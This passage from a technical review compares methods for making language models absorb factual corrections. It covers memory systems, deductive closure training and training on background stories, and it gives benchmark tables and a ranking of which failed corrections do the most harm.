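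The two statements sit in a long history of unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all. Chao and colleagues then test the assistant in three ways:

- **Direct question:** Does the user still commute by bike?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Ordinary request:** Can you suggest how to commute this week?

In each pair of percentages in the table, the first is for changes to the same attribute and the second is for changes that spread to another attribute. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems, both running on GPT-4o-mini.

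| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 2 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 4 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 53 / 22 | 1 / 1 | 24 / 8 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, usually identified an outdated memory when asked about it, but often answered as if the memory were still true when a question assumed it was. Such a model has not fully incorporated the new fact. Newer models may do better.

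For LightMem, compliance with new evidence was a far bigger problem than retrieval. On direct questions, its search returned the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but even then 56% of the answers were wrong. When the question contained a false premise, 99% were wrong. The problem began when the new evidence arrived. The search found the corresponding old memory in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old memories as needing an update.

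CUPMEM, which Chao and colleagues designed, makes that decision as each new conversation comes in. It checks old memories in areas of life the news might affect, such as the user's commute after a house move. It then keeps each memory, replaces it, marks it stale, or marks the matter as unknown. The last option is a contraction. CUPMEM's gains are mostly on direct questions and false premises, and it did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests.

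Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a holiday in the desert would also explain this.

### Deriving the consequences before training

A model can use a reasoning trace to work out what follows from a correction, but it doesn't keep the conclusions after it answers. Two methods have the model do this reasoning in advance and then train it on the conclusions to store them in its weights.

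The earlier one is deductive closure training, which Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. It starts from a seed statement and has three steps:

1. The model writes statements that the seed implies and others that it contradicts.
2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The software then picks the most probable combination of true and false labels that is logically consistent.
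3. The model trains on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the seed is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. It gives 0.1 to "The tower is in Italy", which the seed implies, and 0.9 to "The tower is in Paris", which the seed contradicts. If the seed is labeled true, the Italy statement must be true and the Paris statement false, which scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the seed is labeled false, the other two statements can take either label, and the best combination scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The procedure would therefore reject the correction if it could choose the seed's label. For updates, Akyürek and colleagues fix the seed as true, which builds in the Success postulate, and train only on the seed and its implications.

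Deductive closure training was tested on Llama 2 7B with MQuAKE's invented edits. For 10 edits, the best version of the method answered 41.7% of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 15.3% for MeLLo, 11.1% for MEMIT and 0.7% for fine-tuning on the edits alone. For 1,000 edits, the best version scored 15.4% and MeLLo 11.4%. The method also helped with reversed facts. After ordinary training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model could name the parent's child only 2.2% of the time, and deductive closure training raised this to 48.3%. The experiments derived only one layer of implications, so the method could still miss a consequence of a consequence.

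### Training on background stories

Gao and colleagues train a model on questions that it can answer only by using the new fact as an intermediate step. For the tower, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Another language model writes a short news story in which the tower moves to Rome.
2. The model being corrected writes 30 to 60 questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" A filter removes those that don't depend on the new fact.
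3. A copy of the model, the teacher, answers each question with the story in its prompt.
4. The student, which usually doesn't see the story, learns to give the same answers.

With c for the story, q for the question and r for the teacher's response, training minimizes the divergence

KL( p_θ(r | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(r | q) )

where θ is the teacher's weights and θ′ the student's. The divergence is zero when the student without the story assigns the same probabilities as the teacher with it. The teacher's response can be just an answer or a full reasoning trace.

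The next table shows the percentage of multi-hop questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, first without and then with a written trace. The realistic edits include making fictional people heads of government or company chiefs. "Direct questions" refers to the same training method, but with questions that simply ask for the new fact.

| Training | Realistic edits | Questions needing 2–3 realistic edits | Invented MQuAKE edits |
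|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4 / 4 | 16 / 21 | 18 / 14 |
| Direct questions, answers only | 89 / 92 | 63 / 84 | 36 / 42 |
| Multi-hop questions, answers only | 94 / 94 | 72 / 99 | 89 / 44 |
| Multi-hop questions, full traces | – / 90 | – / 58 | – / 83 |

So a model can apply the consequences of a correction without writing out a reasoning trace. This result is much better than the one Balesni and colleagues got with separately learned facts, but Gao and colleagues gave the model far more practice in using each fact, and some of that practice resembles the test. For example, one training question asks who leads the country of Shakespeare's birth, and a test question asks for the head of state of another person's country. However, the method also did well on ReCoE, a benchmark that includes counting and sorting, scoring 78.9% without a trace, compared with 65.5% for training on direct questions.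 The figures for questions that need two or three edits come from only 32 questions, some of them yes-or-no.

The fall from 89% to 44% on the invented edits happened because the model returned to its old beliefs. In one trace, it recalled that Japan's official language was now Swedish, then wrote that in reality it was Japanese and answered with that. Training on full traces mostly prevented this but lowered the scores on realistic edits, because the model sometimes repeated irrelevant steps from its training. Slocum and colleagues saw no consistent loss of belief when they made the same model reason for longer, but they had trained it on thousands of documents per fact.

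Training on traces depended on the stories. When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher only a sentence stating the fact, the score on realistic edits fell from 90% to 1%. The teacher had filled its traces with remarks such as "That's probably a fictional scenario", and the student learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

After five successive batches of invented edits, the trained model still correctly answered 83% of the multi-hop questions about earlier batches when it wrote out its reasoning, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not drop. Its accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 96.5% to 87.1%, still slightly above RippleCOT's 84.1%. The two methods scored about the same on multi-hop questions (83.0% against 83.2%), but the trained model did better on reworded questions (82.8% against 77.2%). It also needed an average of only 32 tokens of input per question,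 compared with 775 for RippleCOT, but training took about 15 minutes of computing time per fact on a specialized chip.

### Which failures do the most harm

A failed correction does more harm to the person making it if it leaves the model worse than before or if they are unlikely to notice the failure.

By that standard, accepting a false correction is the worst failure. The usual tests count it as a success because the model gives the new answer and draws the consequences, and a method that spreads corrections well also spreads mistakes. Mao and colleagues found that models readily adopt false edits while their scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely change. The models had received only a few edits before those tests. Weight edits often disturbed neighbouring facts, so checking nearby facts might catch false edits that the general tests miss. If corrections are kept in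 an outside memory, someone can read through them and delete the false one, but the weights contain no such list.

Damage to unrelated beliefs comes next. It also makes the model worse than before, but a broad test before and after the correction will usually reveal it. The damage is most serious after long runs of weight edits, as in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

When a correction fixes a model's answer to the direct question but not to the questions that follow from it, the model usually does no worse on those other questions, since it would have given the old answers anyway. The danger is that the developer believes the correction is complete, as could easily have happened with the edit to Harry Potter's school in ThinkEval.

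When longer reasoning leads a model back to its old belief, the change is easier to detect because it often appears in the trace. But in a reasoning model, this can happen on almost any question. Training the model not to doubt corrections is the obvious remedy, but it also makes the model more likely to accept false ones, such as the claim that Japan's official language is Swedish, which one model correctly rejected.

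This order would change for someone who makes a few carefully checked corrections. False corrections would be rare, and damage to unrelated beliefs would probably be small, so the main risk would be consequences that nobody tested.
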